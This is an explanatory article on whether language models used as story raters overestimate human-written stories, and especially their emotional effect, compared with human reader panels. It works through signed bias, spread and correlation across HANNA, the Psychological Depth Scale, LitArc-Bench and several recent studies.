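# Do language models overestimate how strongly human-written stories move readers? Detecting and correcting inflated ratings

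## What does it mean to rate the emotion in a story?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to write and answer in ordinary language. Researchers also use these models to judge writing, asking them to score a short story from 1 to 5 for coherence, surprise or emotional effect, and using the score where they would once have used human judgement. A model used this way is a *model rater*, often called an "LLM judge" (for "large language model") in research papers. The *reader panel* is the group of people whose ratings of the same texts are compared with the model's.

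Using a language model to rate stories is cheaper and faster than using human readers. For *Measuring Psychological Depth in Language Models*, Harel-Canada, Zhou and colleagues (2024) paid five students $100 each to rate 97 short stories, which took them nearly eight hours on average. A model can do the same job in minutes. But its scores are useful only if they resemble the ones readers would have given, and checking this requires knowing what the scores measure, which is easy to get wrong with emotion.

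### From a story to a number

In *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics*, Chhun, Colombo and colleagues (2022) followed the usual method to build HANNA, a collection of 1,056 short stories with human ratings. People wrote 96 of the stories, each in response to a short prompt, and ten computer systems wrote the rest. The researchers gave readers a short definition of each criterion and a scale from 1 to 5 with every point described. For example, they defined surprise as how surprising the end of the story was, and a 2 meant that the reader could easily predict the ending after a few sentences. Three paid online workers scored each story, and the mean of their scores became its human score. To catch people who had not read the text, the team rejected ratings that took under 30 seconds and had workers write down the name of the first character.

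A model gets the same task in the form of text. In *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?*, Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel (2024) gave models the writing prompt and the story, followed by an instruction to rate the story from 1 to 5 on one criterion. A small program then extracted the rating from the model's reply. The researchers tried four versions of the request. They asked for only a rating in the first and for an explanation as well in the second. In the third, they added HANNA's description of each point on the scale, and in the fourth, they instead included a human-written story for reference. Because a model's replies can differ from run to run, they submitted every version three times.

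Three runs of one model are a poor substitute for three readers, though, because averaging them reduces random variation but not any bias that the model shows on every run. Harel-Canada and colleagues tried to get more variety by having each model take on five different personas. GPT-4o's five personas still agreed with each other more than the five students did, scoring 0.92 against 0.72 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement.

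### Emotion in the text and emotion in the reader

*Expressed emotion* is the emotion that a text shows, through its characters or its wording. *Evoked emotion* is the emotion that the reader reports feeling. An invented passage shows how far apart they can be:

> Martin was heartbroken. He wept, he howled, he beat the table with both fists. Nobody had ever known such grief, such utter despair. "I cannot bear it!" he screamed, and he wept again.

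On a five-point scale for expressed emotion this is a 5; the passage contains almost nothing else. On a scale for evoked emotion most readers would probably give it a 1 or a 2, since they do not know who Martin is or what he has lost. (Some might laugh, which is a feeling too, if hardly the one the writer wanted.)

Readers can also feel more than the writer expresses. *EmoBank* (Buechel and Hahn, 2022) gives the example of the headline "Italy defeats France in the World Cup Final", which a journalist can write without any feeling but which Italian and French readers are unlikely to take so calmly. Buechel and Hahn collected ratings of about 10,000 English sentences under two instruction sheets, one about the feeling the author expresses and one about the feeling the sentence evokes. On average, ratings of the evoked feeling were further from the neutral midpoint. This shows that the question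 changes the score, but it is little evidence of how large the gap is in stories, because these were single sentences, mostly from outside fiction.

On the sheet for evoked emotion, raters also had to imagine how people in general would react and set aside their own reaction. This is probably the better question for a model too, because its score is useful as a forecast of what readers will report, whether or not the model has feelings.

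Suppose a researcher asks readers how much the Martin passage moved them, but asks a model to "rate the emotion in this passage". The readers average 1.5 and the model returns a 5. The 3.5-point gap may not be an overestimate, because the model was asked a different question, and 5 is a sensible answer to it. For a fair comparison, the researcher would ask the readers and the model the same question, using the same scale with the same labels on its points.

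### Three instruments

Three sets of criteria recur in research on how models rate stories. The first is the six HANNA criteria. The second is the Psychological Depth Scale, which Harel-Canada and colleagues developed by reducing 143 candidate criteria from 95 articles and books to five. The third describes a feeling by its valence, arousal and dominance, dimensions that psychologists have used for decades. In *LitArc-Bench*, Su, Wei and colleagues (2026) had 81 adults rate 39 Chinese-language literary excerpts on those dimensions from 1 to 9, pausing at seven points in each excerpt.

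| Instrument | Criterion | What the reader rates | Evoked emotion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANNA (1–5) | Relevance | how well the story matches its prompt | no |
| | Coherence | how much the story makes sense | no |
| | Empathy | how well the reader understood the characters' emotions | in part |
| | Surprise | how surprising the ending was | only surprise itself |
| | Engagement | how much the reader engaged with the story | no, mainly interest |
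| | Complexity | how elaborate the story is | no |
| Psychological Depth Scale (1–5) | Authenticity | how true the story feels to human experience | no |
| | Emotion provocation | how far the story provokes emotion of any kind | yes |
| | Empathy | how far the story evokes empathy | yes |
| | Engagement | how well the story holds the reader | no, mainly attention |
| | Narrative complexity | how intricate the plot and characters are | no |
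| Valence, arousal, dominance (1–9) | Valence | extremely unpleasant to extremely pleasant | yes, in LitArc-Bench |
| | Arousal | extremely calm to extremely activated | yes, in LitArc-Bench |
| | Dominance | extremely powerless to extremely in control | yes, in LitArc-Bench |

Emotion provocation is the most direct measure of how strongly a story moves its reader. On the rating form, 1 means "Unmoving" and 5 means "Highly Emotional". But even this measure mixed the emotion a reader feels with the emotion a story depicts. In the tutorial that prepared the students, the questions under the same heading were about how well the writing depicts emotional experiences and whether it shows rather than tells. A student who followed the tutorial could have given marks for craft. One student scored a story 3 for emotion provocation and commented, "I wasn't really emotional, but it was a good read."

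HANNA's empathy scale combines recognising a character's emotions with being moved by them. A story gets a 3 if the reader recognised specific emotions in at least one character, but a 4 or 5 requires that a character involved the reader emotionally. Martin's feelings are obvious but few readers would share them, so his story would get a 3. A model that sees only the short definition of empathy, how well the reader understood the characters' emotions, could reasonably give it a 5. The two-point difference would look like inflation but would come entirely from the wording. In the 2024 experiment, only one of the four prompts included the descriptions of the scale points.

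It is also unclear which meaning a model will use. Chhun and colleagues print a sample reply in which the model rates a story 2 for empathy, giving as its reason that it felt no strong emotional connection to the characters. This treats empathy as evoked emotion. *What Makes a Good Story and How Can We Measure It?* (Yang and Jin, 2024) also defines empathy as the story's power to arouse the reader's emotional experience, and lists HANNA among the data sets that cover it. Anyone who relies on that label will assume that HANNA's empathy scores measure evoked emotion, which they do only partly. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026) makes a firmer distinction, classing readers' empathetic reactions as outside the narrative text.

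Valence, arousal and dominance can describe either kind of emotion, and Buechel and Hahn used them for both. In LitArc-Bench, the three ratings measure evoked emotion, because the instruction was to rate "the feeling evoked in you". Valence measures how pleasant a feeling is, so a story that leaves its reader in grief should score near 1. A model that rates valence lower than readers do has predicted a less pleasant feeling, and possibly a stronger one. Arousal is the closest of the three to intensity. Dominance is the weakest for comparing models with people, as Su and colleagues acknowledge, because their instructions invited readers to take the perspective of someone in the situation and the models' prompt omitted this.

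### Level, spread and order

Take three stories, a reader panel and two imaginary models.

| | Story A | Story B | Story C | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers' mean score | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Model 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 4 | 4.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The *mean* is the sum of the scores divided by how many there are. The *standard deviation* describes how far scores typically lie from their mean. The readers' scores lie 1, 0 and 1 from their mean, and the squares of these distances add up to 2. Dividing by one less than the number of scores, which is also 2, gives 1. The standard deviation is the square root of that, which is 1.

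*Signed bias* is the model's mean score minus the readers' mean score on the same texts. It is +1 for Model 1 and +1.5 for Model 2. A positive bias that persists across a set of texts is *rating inflation*. The *spread ratio* is the standard deviation of the model's scores across texts divided by the standard deviation of the readers' mean scores. It is 1 for Model 1 and 0.5 for Model 2, so Model 2's scores vary half as much from story to story as the readers' mean scores do.

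*Correlation* measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It ranges from −1 (an exact linear relation in which one rises as the other falls) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (an exact linear relation in which both rise together). Both models have a correlation of 1 with the readers. Adding a point to every score or halving the distances between scores doesn't change the correlation. A *rank correlation* uses only the order of the stories and is also 1 here.

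Model 1 ranks the stories in the same order as readers do but scores each one a point too high. Whether this is a problem depends on how the scores are used. An editor who wants the most moving of the three would pick Story C using either the readers' scores or Model 1's. An editor who accepts every story with a score of at least 4 would accept one story using the readers' scores, two using Model 1's, and all three using Model 2's.

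In real ratings, too, a model's bias and its correlation with readers can vary separately. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026), readers and a model scored 100 human-written stories from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, none of which is directly about evoked emotion. The model's mean was 1.69 points above the readers' for elaboration and 1.57 above for surprise, but the rank correlation was 0.31 for elaboration and 0.01 for surprise. In LitArc-Bench, GPT-5.6-sol followed the rise and fall of valence within an excerpt rather well, with a median correlation of 0.725, but its scores were 0.71 points below the readers' on the nine-point scale. A high correlation therefore does not rule out bias in either direction.

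### The readers' mean is an estimate

In one HANNA prompt, an exterminator must fight, after death, every animal he ever killed. Three people read the human-written story for that prompt and gave it 1, 3 and 3 for empathy on a five-point scale. Its official score is the mean, 2.33. The standard deviation of the three scores is 1.15, and dividing it by the square root of the number of readers gives the *standard error*, a rough measure of how much the mean would vary with different readers from the same pool. Here it is 0.67 points. With eleven readers who disagreed to the same degree, it would be 0.35. Readers routinely disagree about literary texts, and small panels are common.

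Over many stories, this noise largely cancels out of the signed bias, because some panels rate too high and others too low. But it lowers the correlation, so even a model that predicted the true average reaction to every story would correlate imperfectly with panels of three. It also spreads the readers' means more widely than the true averages, which lowers the spread ratio and can make a model's ratings look more compressed than they are.

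Adding more stories will not remove a leaning that the readers share. Three workers supplied over 78% of all the ratings in HANNA. If those three happened to be strict, a model that agreed with readers at large could look generous across the whole collection. Five students from the English and psychology departments of one university rated the 97 stories for the Psychological Depth Scale, so a signed bias measured against their scores is relative to those five people.

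## Do models score human-written stories higher than readers do?

Some models score human-written stories higher than readers do. The model that Tutone and colleagues tested on 100 such stories gave higher scores than readers on all 11 criteria, with an average signed bias of 1.34 points on a five-point scale. Two other studies from 2026 also compared model and human scores for the same human-written stories, but neither reports the means needed to calculate a signed bias. In one of them, an older model tended to score below the human raters and a newer model above them.

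### One judge and 115 readers

Tutone and colleagues drew their 100 human-written stories at random from WritingPrompts, a collection of stories that Reddit users wrote in response to prompts. They added 100 AI-written stories, 20 each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 3. The model rater was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a 2024 Meta model that anyone can download. The researchers chose it so that others could repeat the work, and they used only one rater model because they lacked the computing resources to compare several. They did not tell the readers or the model who had written each story.

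The researchers first asked Llama for all 11 scores in one reply, but the scores were so closely correlated that the model barely distinguished a fluent but derivative story from a rough but original one. They then used a separate conversation for each story and criterion, defined only that criterion in the prompt, and ran the whole procedure three times.

The 115 readers were volunteers, including professors, students and people outside universities. A website showed them one story at a time, and they could stop whenever they liked. They completed 441 evaluations, about 2.2 per story.

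The table gives the results for the human-written stories. The figure after each ± is the standard error.

| Criterion | Readers' mean | Model's mean | Signed bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 2.90 ± 0.09 | 4.65 ± 0.06 | +1.75 |
| Creativity | 3.16 ± 0.09 | 4.90 ± 0.04 | +1.74 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 ± 0.09 | 4.86 ± 0.04 | +1.69 |
| Surprise | 3.20 ± 0.09 | 4.77 ± 0.06 | +1.57 |
| Originality | 3.13 ± 0.09 | 4.68 ± 0.06 | +1.55 |
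| Flexibility | 3.04 ± 0.08 | 4.34 ± 0.09 | +1.30 |
| Effectiveness | 3.32 ± 0.08 | 4.61 ± 0.06 | +1.29 |
| Novelty | 3.03 ± 0.09 | 4.20 ± 0.11 | +1.17 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 ± 0.07 | 4.42 ± 0.09 | +1.15 |
| Fluency | 3.44 ± 0.09 | 4.43 ± 0.07 | +0.99 |
| Usefulness | 3.03 ± 0.08 | 3.53 ± 0.17 | +0.50 |

Readers rated the stories near the middle of the scale on every criterion, while the model rated them near the top on most. For creativity, the model gave the 100 stories an average of 4.9 out of 5, and readers gave them 3.16.

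Chance in the choice of stories and readers is unlikely to explain these gaps. The smallest gap, for usefulness, is 0.50 points. Its standard error is √(0.08² + 0.17²), or 0.19, if the errors in the two means are independent, so the gap is 2.7 times its standard error. The gap for value is about 16 times its standard error.

The order of the criteria in the table is less informative. Scores are capped at 5, so a model can exceed a readers' mean of 3.16 by at most 1.84 points, and the bias for creativity is already 1.74. If the scale had a higher maximum, the model might have overrated creativity by far more than value.

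Value is also the study's closest measure of evoked emotion. It covers whether the reading experience is "enriching, interesting, or emotionally engaging" and whether the text has literary quality. A story can score high on value without moving anyone, so the 1.75 points cannot show whether the model overestimated readers' emotional reactions.

### Did the readers and the model answer the same question?

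Readers and the model received the same definitions of the criteria but different descriptions of the scale. For readers, 1 meant poor and 5 meant excellent. The model's instructions described a 1 as no evidence for the aspect or evidence to the contrary, and a 5 as "clear, strong, unambiguous evidence for the aspect."

Suppose the last line of a story reveals that the narrator has been dead all along. A reader who has met this ending a dozen times might give it a 2 for surprise. But the definition of surprise refers to plot twists, and the story has one, so a 5 is defensible on the model's scale. Elaboration has the same problem, because a judge can easily find vivid descriptions in a text whether or not they are good. Some of the 1.34 points may therefore come from the wording of the model's scale. To find out how much, the researchers would have to run the judge again with the readers'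 scale.

The usefulness ratings have a separate problem because the model had to judge how well each story answered the initial request without seeing the writing prompt. It received only the story and the definition of usefulness.

The language of the stories may also have affected the readers' scores. The website offered each story in English and Italian, and 105 of the 115 readers were native speakers of Italian. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human-written stories, so anyone who read them in Italian was rating Gemini's sentences as well as the author's plot. The translation could have raised or lowered their scores for fluency and authenticity. It is less likely to explain the gap of more than a point and a half in surprise, which depends mostly on what happens in the story.

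### Agreement on which stories are better

Tutone and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation to check whether the model ranked the stories in the same order as readers did. Ignoring ties, the correlation is the share of story pairs that the model and readers put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.

Elaboration had the highest of the 11 correlations, at 0.31, which would correspond to agreement on about 66 of every 100 pairs. The correlation was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise, which is no better than chance. With 100 stories, the correlations for surprise, effectiveness, novelty and usefulness were too weak to distinguish from zero.

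Panels of two or three readers would have lowered the correlations for any judge. This model lowered them further by giving so many stories a 5 that its scores often didn't rank one story above another.

Readers and the model also differed in which criteria correlated with creativity. Readers' creativity scores correlated most strongly with their scores for novelty, originality, surprise, value, effectiveness and authenticity. The model's creativity scores correlated most strongly with elaboration and showed no correlation with surprise. A richly detailed story with a predictable plot could therefore score well with the model and poorly with readers.

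### What the standard errors reveal about spread

On human-written stories, the model's standard errors are smaller than the readers' on seven criteria and larger on four: authenticity, flexibility, novelty and usefulness. A standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of scores. Tutone and colleagues do not state which scores they counted, so the standard errors alone do not show whether the model's scores varied more or less than the readers'.

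The researchers must have calculated the model's standard error of 0.17 for usefulness from about 100 scores, one per story, although three runs on 100 stories produce 300 scores per criterion. With 300 scores, the standard deviation would be 0.17 × √300, which is 2.9. On a scale from 1 to 5 it can hardly exceed 2, the value when half the scores are 1s and half are 5s. With 100 scores, the standard deviation is 1.7. Even this is close to the maximum for scores with a mean of 3.53, so the model must have given mostly very high or very low marks for usefulness. The missing writing prompt may be the reason.

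The readers' standard errors allow two interpretations. Take elaboration, where the figure is 0.09:

- If it comes from 100 story means, those means have a standard deviation of 0.09 × √100, or 0.9.
- If it comes from about 220 individual ratings, the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.09 × √220, or 1.33. Averaging the readers of each story cancels some of their disagreement, so the story means vary less than that. If the variation were all disagreement, their standard deviation would be 1.33 divided by √2.2, which is again 0.9. If readers of the same story always agreed, it would stay at 1.33.

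On either interpretation, the readers' mean scores for the stories therefore have a standard deviation of at least about 0.9, assuming the stories had similar numbers of readers. The model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, so the spread ratio for elaboration is between 0.30 and 0.44. On the other six criteria where the model's standard error is smaller, its scores also varied less than the readers' means on both interpretations.

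The model's scores clearly varied more than readers' scores only for usefulness. For authenticity, flexibility and novelty, the spread ratio is between 1.1 and 1.3 if the researchers used story means, but could be as low as 0.8 or 0.9 if they used individual ratings, so the conclusion depends on the method.

Noise from the small panels also lowers these ratios. If the story means for elaboration had a standard deviation of 0.9, and ratings of the same story typically had a standard deviation of 1.1, disagreement within panels would account for more than half of the variance in the story means. With a very large panel, the story means would have a standard deviation of about 0.5, and the spread ratio would rise from 0.44 to about 0.8.

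### Full marks for every AI-written story

The ceiling effect is much clearer on the AI-written stories. The model gave all 100 of them a 5 for effectiveness, elaboration, fluency, originality, value and creativity. Readers' mean scores on those six criteria ranged from 3.08 to 3.63. The model's means on four of the other criteria were between 4.90 and 4.98, and only usefulness was noticeably lower, at 4.07.

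When every score is the same, the spread ratio is zero and the correlation is undefined. A company that used this judge to compare the creativity of the five AI systems would get a five-way tie. Subtracting a point and a half from every score would bring the average closer to the readers', but the systems would still be tied.

Tutone and colleagues instead emphasise the model's preference for AI-written stories. Averaged over the 11 criteria, the model scored these 0.40 points above the human-written ones. Readers scored them 0.14 points higher, with statistically significant differences only in authenticity and elaboration. The model's preference thus exceeded readers' by 0.26 points, far less than the 1.34 points by which it overrated the human-written stories. Its true preference may be larger, since it could not score an AI-written story above 5. They call this a self-preference bias,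 but Llama wrote none of the stories, so any similarity to its own writing would come from a style that language models share.

### Other judges, other directions

Tutone and colleagues tested only Llama, so their result might not hold for other models. Haim, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Forma mentis networks predict creativity ratings of short texts*, tested GPT-3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. They used 997 short stories from an earlier experiment, in which people recruited online had four minutes to write four to six sentences using three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". Four people had already rated the creativity of every story from 1 to 5, and the researchers ran each model four times to match the number of human raters.

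The paper reports correlations but no overall means or standard deviations for the ratings. The Pearson correlation with human ratings of creativity was 0.40 for GPT-3.5 and 0.16 for the newer model, Sonnet 3.7.

The paper's Mann–Whitney U test also shows the direction of the difference. The test compares every score in one group with every score in the other and counts how often the first group's is higher, with a tie counting as half. With 997 scores in each group, the human score was higher in 56% of the comparisons with GPT-3.5, but in only 34% of those with Sonnet 3.7. GPT-3.5 therefore tended to score the stories lower than the human raters did, and Sonnet 3.7 tended to score them higher.

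Other figures in the paper suggest that about 61% of Sonnet's ratings were high (a 4 or 5), compared with about 36% of the human raters' ratings. Haim and colleagues trained a program to predict from a story's features whether a rating would be low, middling or high. The program correctly identified 2,329 of Sonnet's high ratings, which was 95% of them, so Sonnet must have given about 2,450 high ratings out of 3,988. The same calculation gives about 1,420 high ratings for the human raters.

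The instructions differed here too. The human raters began by ranking ten stories from least to most creative, which may have encouraged them to use the whole scale. They were also told not to focus too much on length or on the quality of the English. The models received a shorter instruction and rarely gave a 1 or a 5.

Sonnet 3.7 rated the collection as a whole higher than the human readers did, but it gave a mean of only 3.67 to the 15 stories that the paper lists as having a perfect human score. In one story, a kidnapper finishes a ransom letter and realises that he has written his real return address on the envelope. All four readers gave it a 5, while GPT-3.5 averaged 3.25 and Sonnet averaged 2.5. No rater can score above 5, so on stories chosen for their perfect scores, any rater who doesn't fully agree with the readers will score lower than they did. Signed bias is therefore only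 informative on stories that were not selected by their ratings.

Kurry, Delichte and colleagues (2026), in *Establishing the behavioral feasibility of a structured story-generation paradigm for neurophysiological research*, found no sign of a ceiling on human-written stories. They asked 60 students to write a letter to a professor explaining why a major paper would be late. The excuse had to include hieroglyphics, a spaceship and a maze, in that order, and the students had five minutes to write it. (In one letter, the student is abducted by a flying object, befriends a dragon and becomes a princess.)

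ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked through a practice example, then scored each letter from 1 to 5 for originality, coherence and elaboration. The researchers added up the three scores and averaged the two models' totals. On the resulting scale from 3 to 15, the mean was 9.2 (SD 2.1) and the highest total was 12.5. The mean is equivalent to about 3.1 per criterion, close to the middle of the 1-to-5 scale. Llama's mean of 4.86 for elaboration therefore doesn't generalize to every model and every human-written story, though these letters were written in five minutes and may have deserved lower scores.

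Two trained people scored 30 of the letters using the same criteria and scale as the models. Kurry and colleagues measured agreement between the people and the models with an intraclass correlation for consistency, where 1 is perfect. It was 0.50 overall (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.73), ranging from 0.41 for coherence to 0.56 for elaboration. This measure ignores any constant difference between raters, and the paper does not report the human raters' mean, so the models' middling scores could still have been too generous or too strict.

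## Is emotion overestimated more than other qualities?

Evidence that models overestimate emotion more than other qualities of a story is weak. On the human-written stories in HANNA, two small models from 2023 scored empathy higher than readers did and most other criteria lower. Much of that contrast may arise because the models gave nearly the same score for everything. GPT-5.6-sol, a far newer model, scored literary excerpts lower than readers did on all three emotional scales of LitArc-Bench.

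A model that scores every quality a point too high has no particular problem with emotion. To find such a problem, researchers need the same model and the same readers to score the same stories on an emotional criterion and on several others. They can then subtract:

> emotion gap = signed bias on the emotional criterion − average signed bias on the other criteria

If a model scores every quality one point too high, its emotion gap is 0. If another model scores emotion half a point too high and everything else half a point too low, its emotion gap is 1, even though its emotion scores are closer to the readers' than the first model's.

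Emotion provocation, from the Psychological Depth Scale, would be the best criterion for this test. Harel-Canada and colleagues had both students and models score it, but the result Liu and colleagues quote from that study is a correlation, which can't show whether the models scored too high. The correlation between models and students averaged 0.51 across the scale's five criteria and was highest for empathy, at 0.68, so the models matched the students' ordering of stories more closely on empathy than on the other four.

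Tutone and colleagues' results on 100 human-written stories are at most weak evidence that models overestimate emotion more than other qualities. Value, which includes emotional engagement, had the largest bias of the 11 criteria, but its bias was only 0.01 points larger than creativity's.

### Empathy and five other criteria

HANNA allows a closer comparison. In 2022, Chhun and colleagues published readers' mean scores for its 96 human-written stories. In 2024, Chhun and colleagues published the mean scores that two small models, Beluga-13B and Mistral-7B, gave the same stories when asked only for a rating. The table shows the differences between the two sets of means, which neither paper calculates, and lists the criteria in order of the readers' scores.

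| Criterion | Readers | Beluga-13B | Mistral-7B | Beluga's bias | Mistral's bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 4.43 | 3.55 | 3.50 | −0.88 | −0.93 |
| Relevance | 4.17 | 3.37 | 3.48 | −0.80 | −0.69 |
| Engagement | 3.88 | 3.58 | 3.42 | −0.30 | −0.46 |
| Complexity | 3.73 | 3.48 | 3.45 | −0.25 | −0.28 |
| Empathy | 3.22 | 3.42 | 3.69 | +0.20 | +0.47 |
| Surprise | 3.15 | 3.11 | 3.24 | −0.04 | +0.09 |

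Empathy is the only criterion on which both models scored the stories higher than readers did. On the other five criteria, each model's bias averaged −0.45 points. The empathy bias was higher than that average by 0.65 points for Beluga and 0.92 for Mistral. If the errors in the means are independent, the papers' 95% confidence intervals imply a margin of error of about 0.18 points for Beluga's empathy bias and 0.16 for Mistral's. Beluga's empathy bias of +0.20 is barely larger than its margin of error.

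The order of the rows suggests that these gaps come from Beluga's narrow range of ratings rather than from anything special about emotion. The readers' means run from 3.15 to 4.43, while Beluga's run only from 3.11 to 3.58. Readers distinguished sharply between whether a story made sense and whether it involved them emotionally, and Beluga hardly did. Its average over all six criteria was 3.42. If it had given every story that score on every criterion, its bias on empathy would have been the same +0.20.

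Chhun and colleagues suggest that models may respond to formal quality (vocabulary, syntax and grammar) whichever criterion the prompt names, which would explain such flat scores. A model that did this would overrate stories on the criteria that readers score lowest, which in HANNA are empathy and surprise.

Surprise is the fairest comparison for empathy because readers scored the two almost equally. Beluga's bias was 0.24 points higher for empathy than for surprise, and Mistral's was 0.38 points higher. Again assuming independent errors, the margins of error on these differences are about 0.27 and 0.25, so only Mistral's difference exceeds its margin.

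Mistral's scores are also harder to explain as a failure to distinguish between the criteria. Its highest scores were for empathy, while readers ranked empathy fifth out of six qualities. The prompt's wording could explain this, because it mentioned only understanding the characters' emotions and left out the emotional involvement that readers' instructions required for a 4 or 5. Chhun and colleagues tested a prompt with the readers' full descriptions, but they report its average scores only for all criteria combined.

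Comparison with weaker stories may also have raised the readers' ratings and widened the gap. Most of the stories they rated were by computer systems that were weak even for 2022. The best of these systems averaged 2.73 across the six criteria, against 3.76 for people. Chhun and colleagues also showed raters the human-written story beside the one they were scoring, so that they could calibrate their judgement. After several incoherent stories, a reader may well give an ordinary one a 5 for coherence. The models rated each story in a separate request, without this comparison. That difference would make their ratings look low on coherence and relevance, the two criteria that contribute most to the negative average in the emotion gap.

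### Basic and aversive emotions

A single score for empathy also doesn't show which emotions a model gets wrong. *Emotionally Aligned?*, a 2025 symposium paper by Hota, Zhang and Jokinen, compared models with people one emotion at a time. The researchers used 11 vignettes of 100 to 200 words that an earlier team had written to produce particular emotions. Seven targeted emotions the researchers call basic (happiness, joy, pride, boredom, fear, sadness and shame), and four targeted emotions they call aversive (anxiety, despair, irritation and rage).

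The earlier team collected ratings from 106 people, 89 of them women, with an average age of 37. Hota and colleagues gave the models the same vignettes and instructions, asking them to rate the intensity of each emotion from 0 (not at all) to 1 (extremely strong). They ran each model ten times per vignette and averaged the results. Four publicly downloadable models rated all the emotions, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 rated only the aversive ones because of their cost.

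The researchers measured fit with R², the share of the variation in the human ratings that a model's ratings account for.

| Model | R², basic emotions | R², aversive emotions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Phi-4 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | – | 0.61 |
| GPT-4.5 | – | 0.53 |

Llama 3.2 tended to overestimate emotions, especially shame and sadness. Some models rated boredom and shame too high, while others rated them too low. Several models rated the aversive emotions higher than people did across all the stories, most notably GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. GPT-4o had the best fit of the six models on these emotions, but still overestimated their intensity.

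The published error figures do not establish how large the overestimate is. For GPT-4o on the aversive emotions, the root mean squared error (the typical size of an error) was 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper presents its error figures as regression results, so this one probably measures the error that remained after fitting a line to the ratings. Fitting the line would have removed any constant overestimate, which could therefore be large. If the figure instead measures the raw difference between the model's ratings and people's, the average overestimate was at most about 0.02, which is trivial.

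The drop in fit from basic to aversive emotions also calls for caution, because people's average ratings of the aversive emotions differed so little that even a good forecaster would have had trouble explaining the differences. Dividing the error by √(1 − R²) gives the standard deviation of the ratings that the regression tried to predict. For DeepSeek-R1, this is 0.08/√0.32, or 0.14, for the basic emotions and 0.03/√0.80, or 0.03, for the aversive ones. The other models' figures give similar results, as they should if the regressions all predicted the same human ratings.

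These vignettes show that models newer and larger than Beluga can also overestimate emotion. They cannot show whether models overestimate emotion more than other qualities, because neither the people nor the models rated anything else.

### A newer model that scored below readers

LitArc-Bench provides the strongest evidence against a general tendency to overestimate emotion. Su and colleagues collected its reader ratings from two classes at a Beijing university in June 2026. The 39 Chinese-language excerpts had a median length of 747 characters. Nine were by Chinese authors and 30 were translations, mostly from English. Seven of the translations were nonfiction, memoir or criticism. Each excerpt had 5 to 17 readers, with an average of 11.

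The model read the same way the students did, rating valence, arousal and dominance in whole numbers from 1 to 9 after each segment, before receiving the next. It could look back at earlier segments and its own answers. Su and colleagues ran three models this way, once per excerpt, and report the signed bias for GPT-5.6-sol.

| | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol's signed bias | −0.71 | −0.44 | −0.69 |
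| GPT-5.6-sol's median correlation with the readers' mean | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.6-sol's median absolute error | 1.29 | 1.04 | 1.18 |
| A typical reader's correlation with the other readers' mean | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| A typical reader's absolute error | 0.99 | 1.17 | 1.29 |

GPT-5.6-sol's scores mostly rose and fell with the readers' over the seven steps of an excerpt, but it rated the feelings as less pleasant, less aroused and less in control than readers reported. Converted to a five-point scale, the biases are about −0.36 for pleasantness, −0.22 for arousal and −0.35 for control. The arousal bias is similar in size to Beluga's bias on empathy but in the opposite direction.

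A predictor that did not treat the excerpts as stories came closer to the readers' ratings than any of the three models. It combined a dictionary of emotional words with the average course of the readers' ratings on the other 38 excerpts. Its median absolute error was 0.71 for valence and 0.49 for arousal. It followed the rise and fall of feeling much less well than the models did, but unlike them, it had a sample of how these readers used the scale.

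The models also did well on arousal partly because it tended to rise during an excerpt. Readers' average arousal went from 5.03 after the first segment to 5.71 after the sixth, so a model could do fairly well by always predicting a rise. Predicting each excerpt's arousal from the average course of the other 38 gave a median correlation of 0.47 with readers' ratings. GPT-5.6-sol's correlation was higher by a median of 0.17 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.38).

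### Why lower valence is not lower intensity

The valence scale is neutral at 5, so a feeling is strong when its valence is far from 5 in either direction. Suppose readers rate a funeral scene 3 and a family reunion 7, and a model rates both 0.7 lower.

| | Readers' valence | Model's valence | Readers' distance from 5 | Model's distance from 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funeral | 3 | 2.3 | 2 | 2.7 |
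| Reunion | 7 | 6.3 | 2 | 1.3 |

The model has overestimated how strongly the funeral affects readers and underestimated how strongly the reunion does. Its signed bias on valence is −0.7, but its average error in intensity is zero. To measure intensity, a researcher would have to calculate each passage's distance from 5 before averaging, as Buechel and Hahn did for their sentences. GPT-5.6-sol's −0.71 means only that its forecasts were, on average, more negative than the readers' reports.

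Arousal avoids this problem because its scale runs in one direction. GPT-5.6-sol's arousal bias of −0.44 is therefore the best evidence in LitArc-Bench that a model can underestimate how strongly a text affects its readers. But arousal doesn't measure how moved readers are, since someone who finishes a story in quiet grief may report low arousal and still find the story deeply moving. Su and colleagues warn against reducing the three biases to one claim about "affective intensity".

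### How much readers disagreed about arousal

The students also agreed least on arousal. Su and colleagues calculated an intraclass correlation for each excerpt, which estimates how reliable the panel's average ratings were across the seven steps. The median was 0.53 for valence, 0.35 for dominance and 0.26 for arousal. For 11 of the 39 excerpts, the arousal estimate was below zero, which can happen when disagreement between readers is much larger than any change from one step to the next.

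HANNA's readers, by contrast, did not find empathy especially hard to agree on. The reliability of their average rating was 0.34 for empathy, compared with 0.28 for surprise, 0.29 for coherence and 0.56 for complexity.

Low reliability for arousal makes the model's correlations harder to interpret. GPT-5.6-sol had a higher correlation than a typical reader on 82% of the excerpts, but this does not make it a better reader than the students. Averaging the students' ratings removes much of the individual differences between them, so a model that predicts common reactions will resemble the average more than any one person does.

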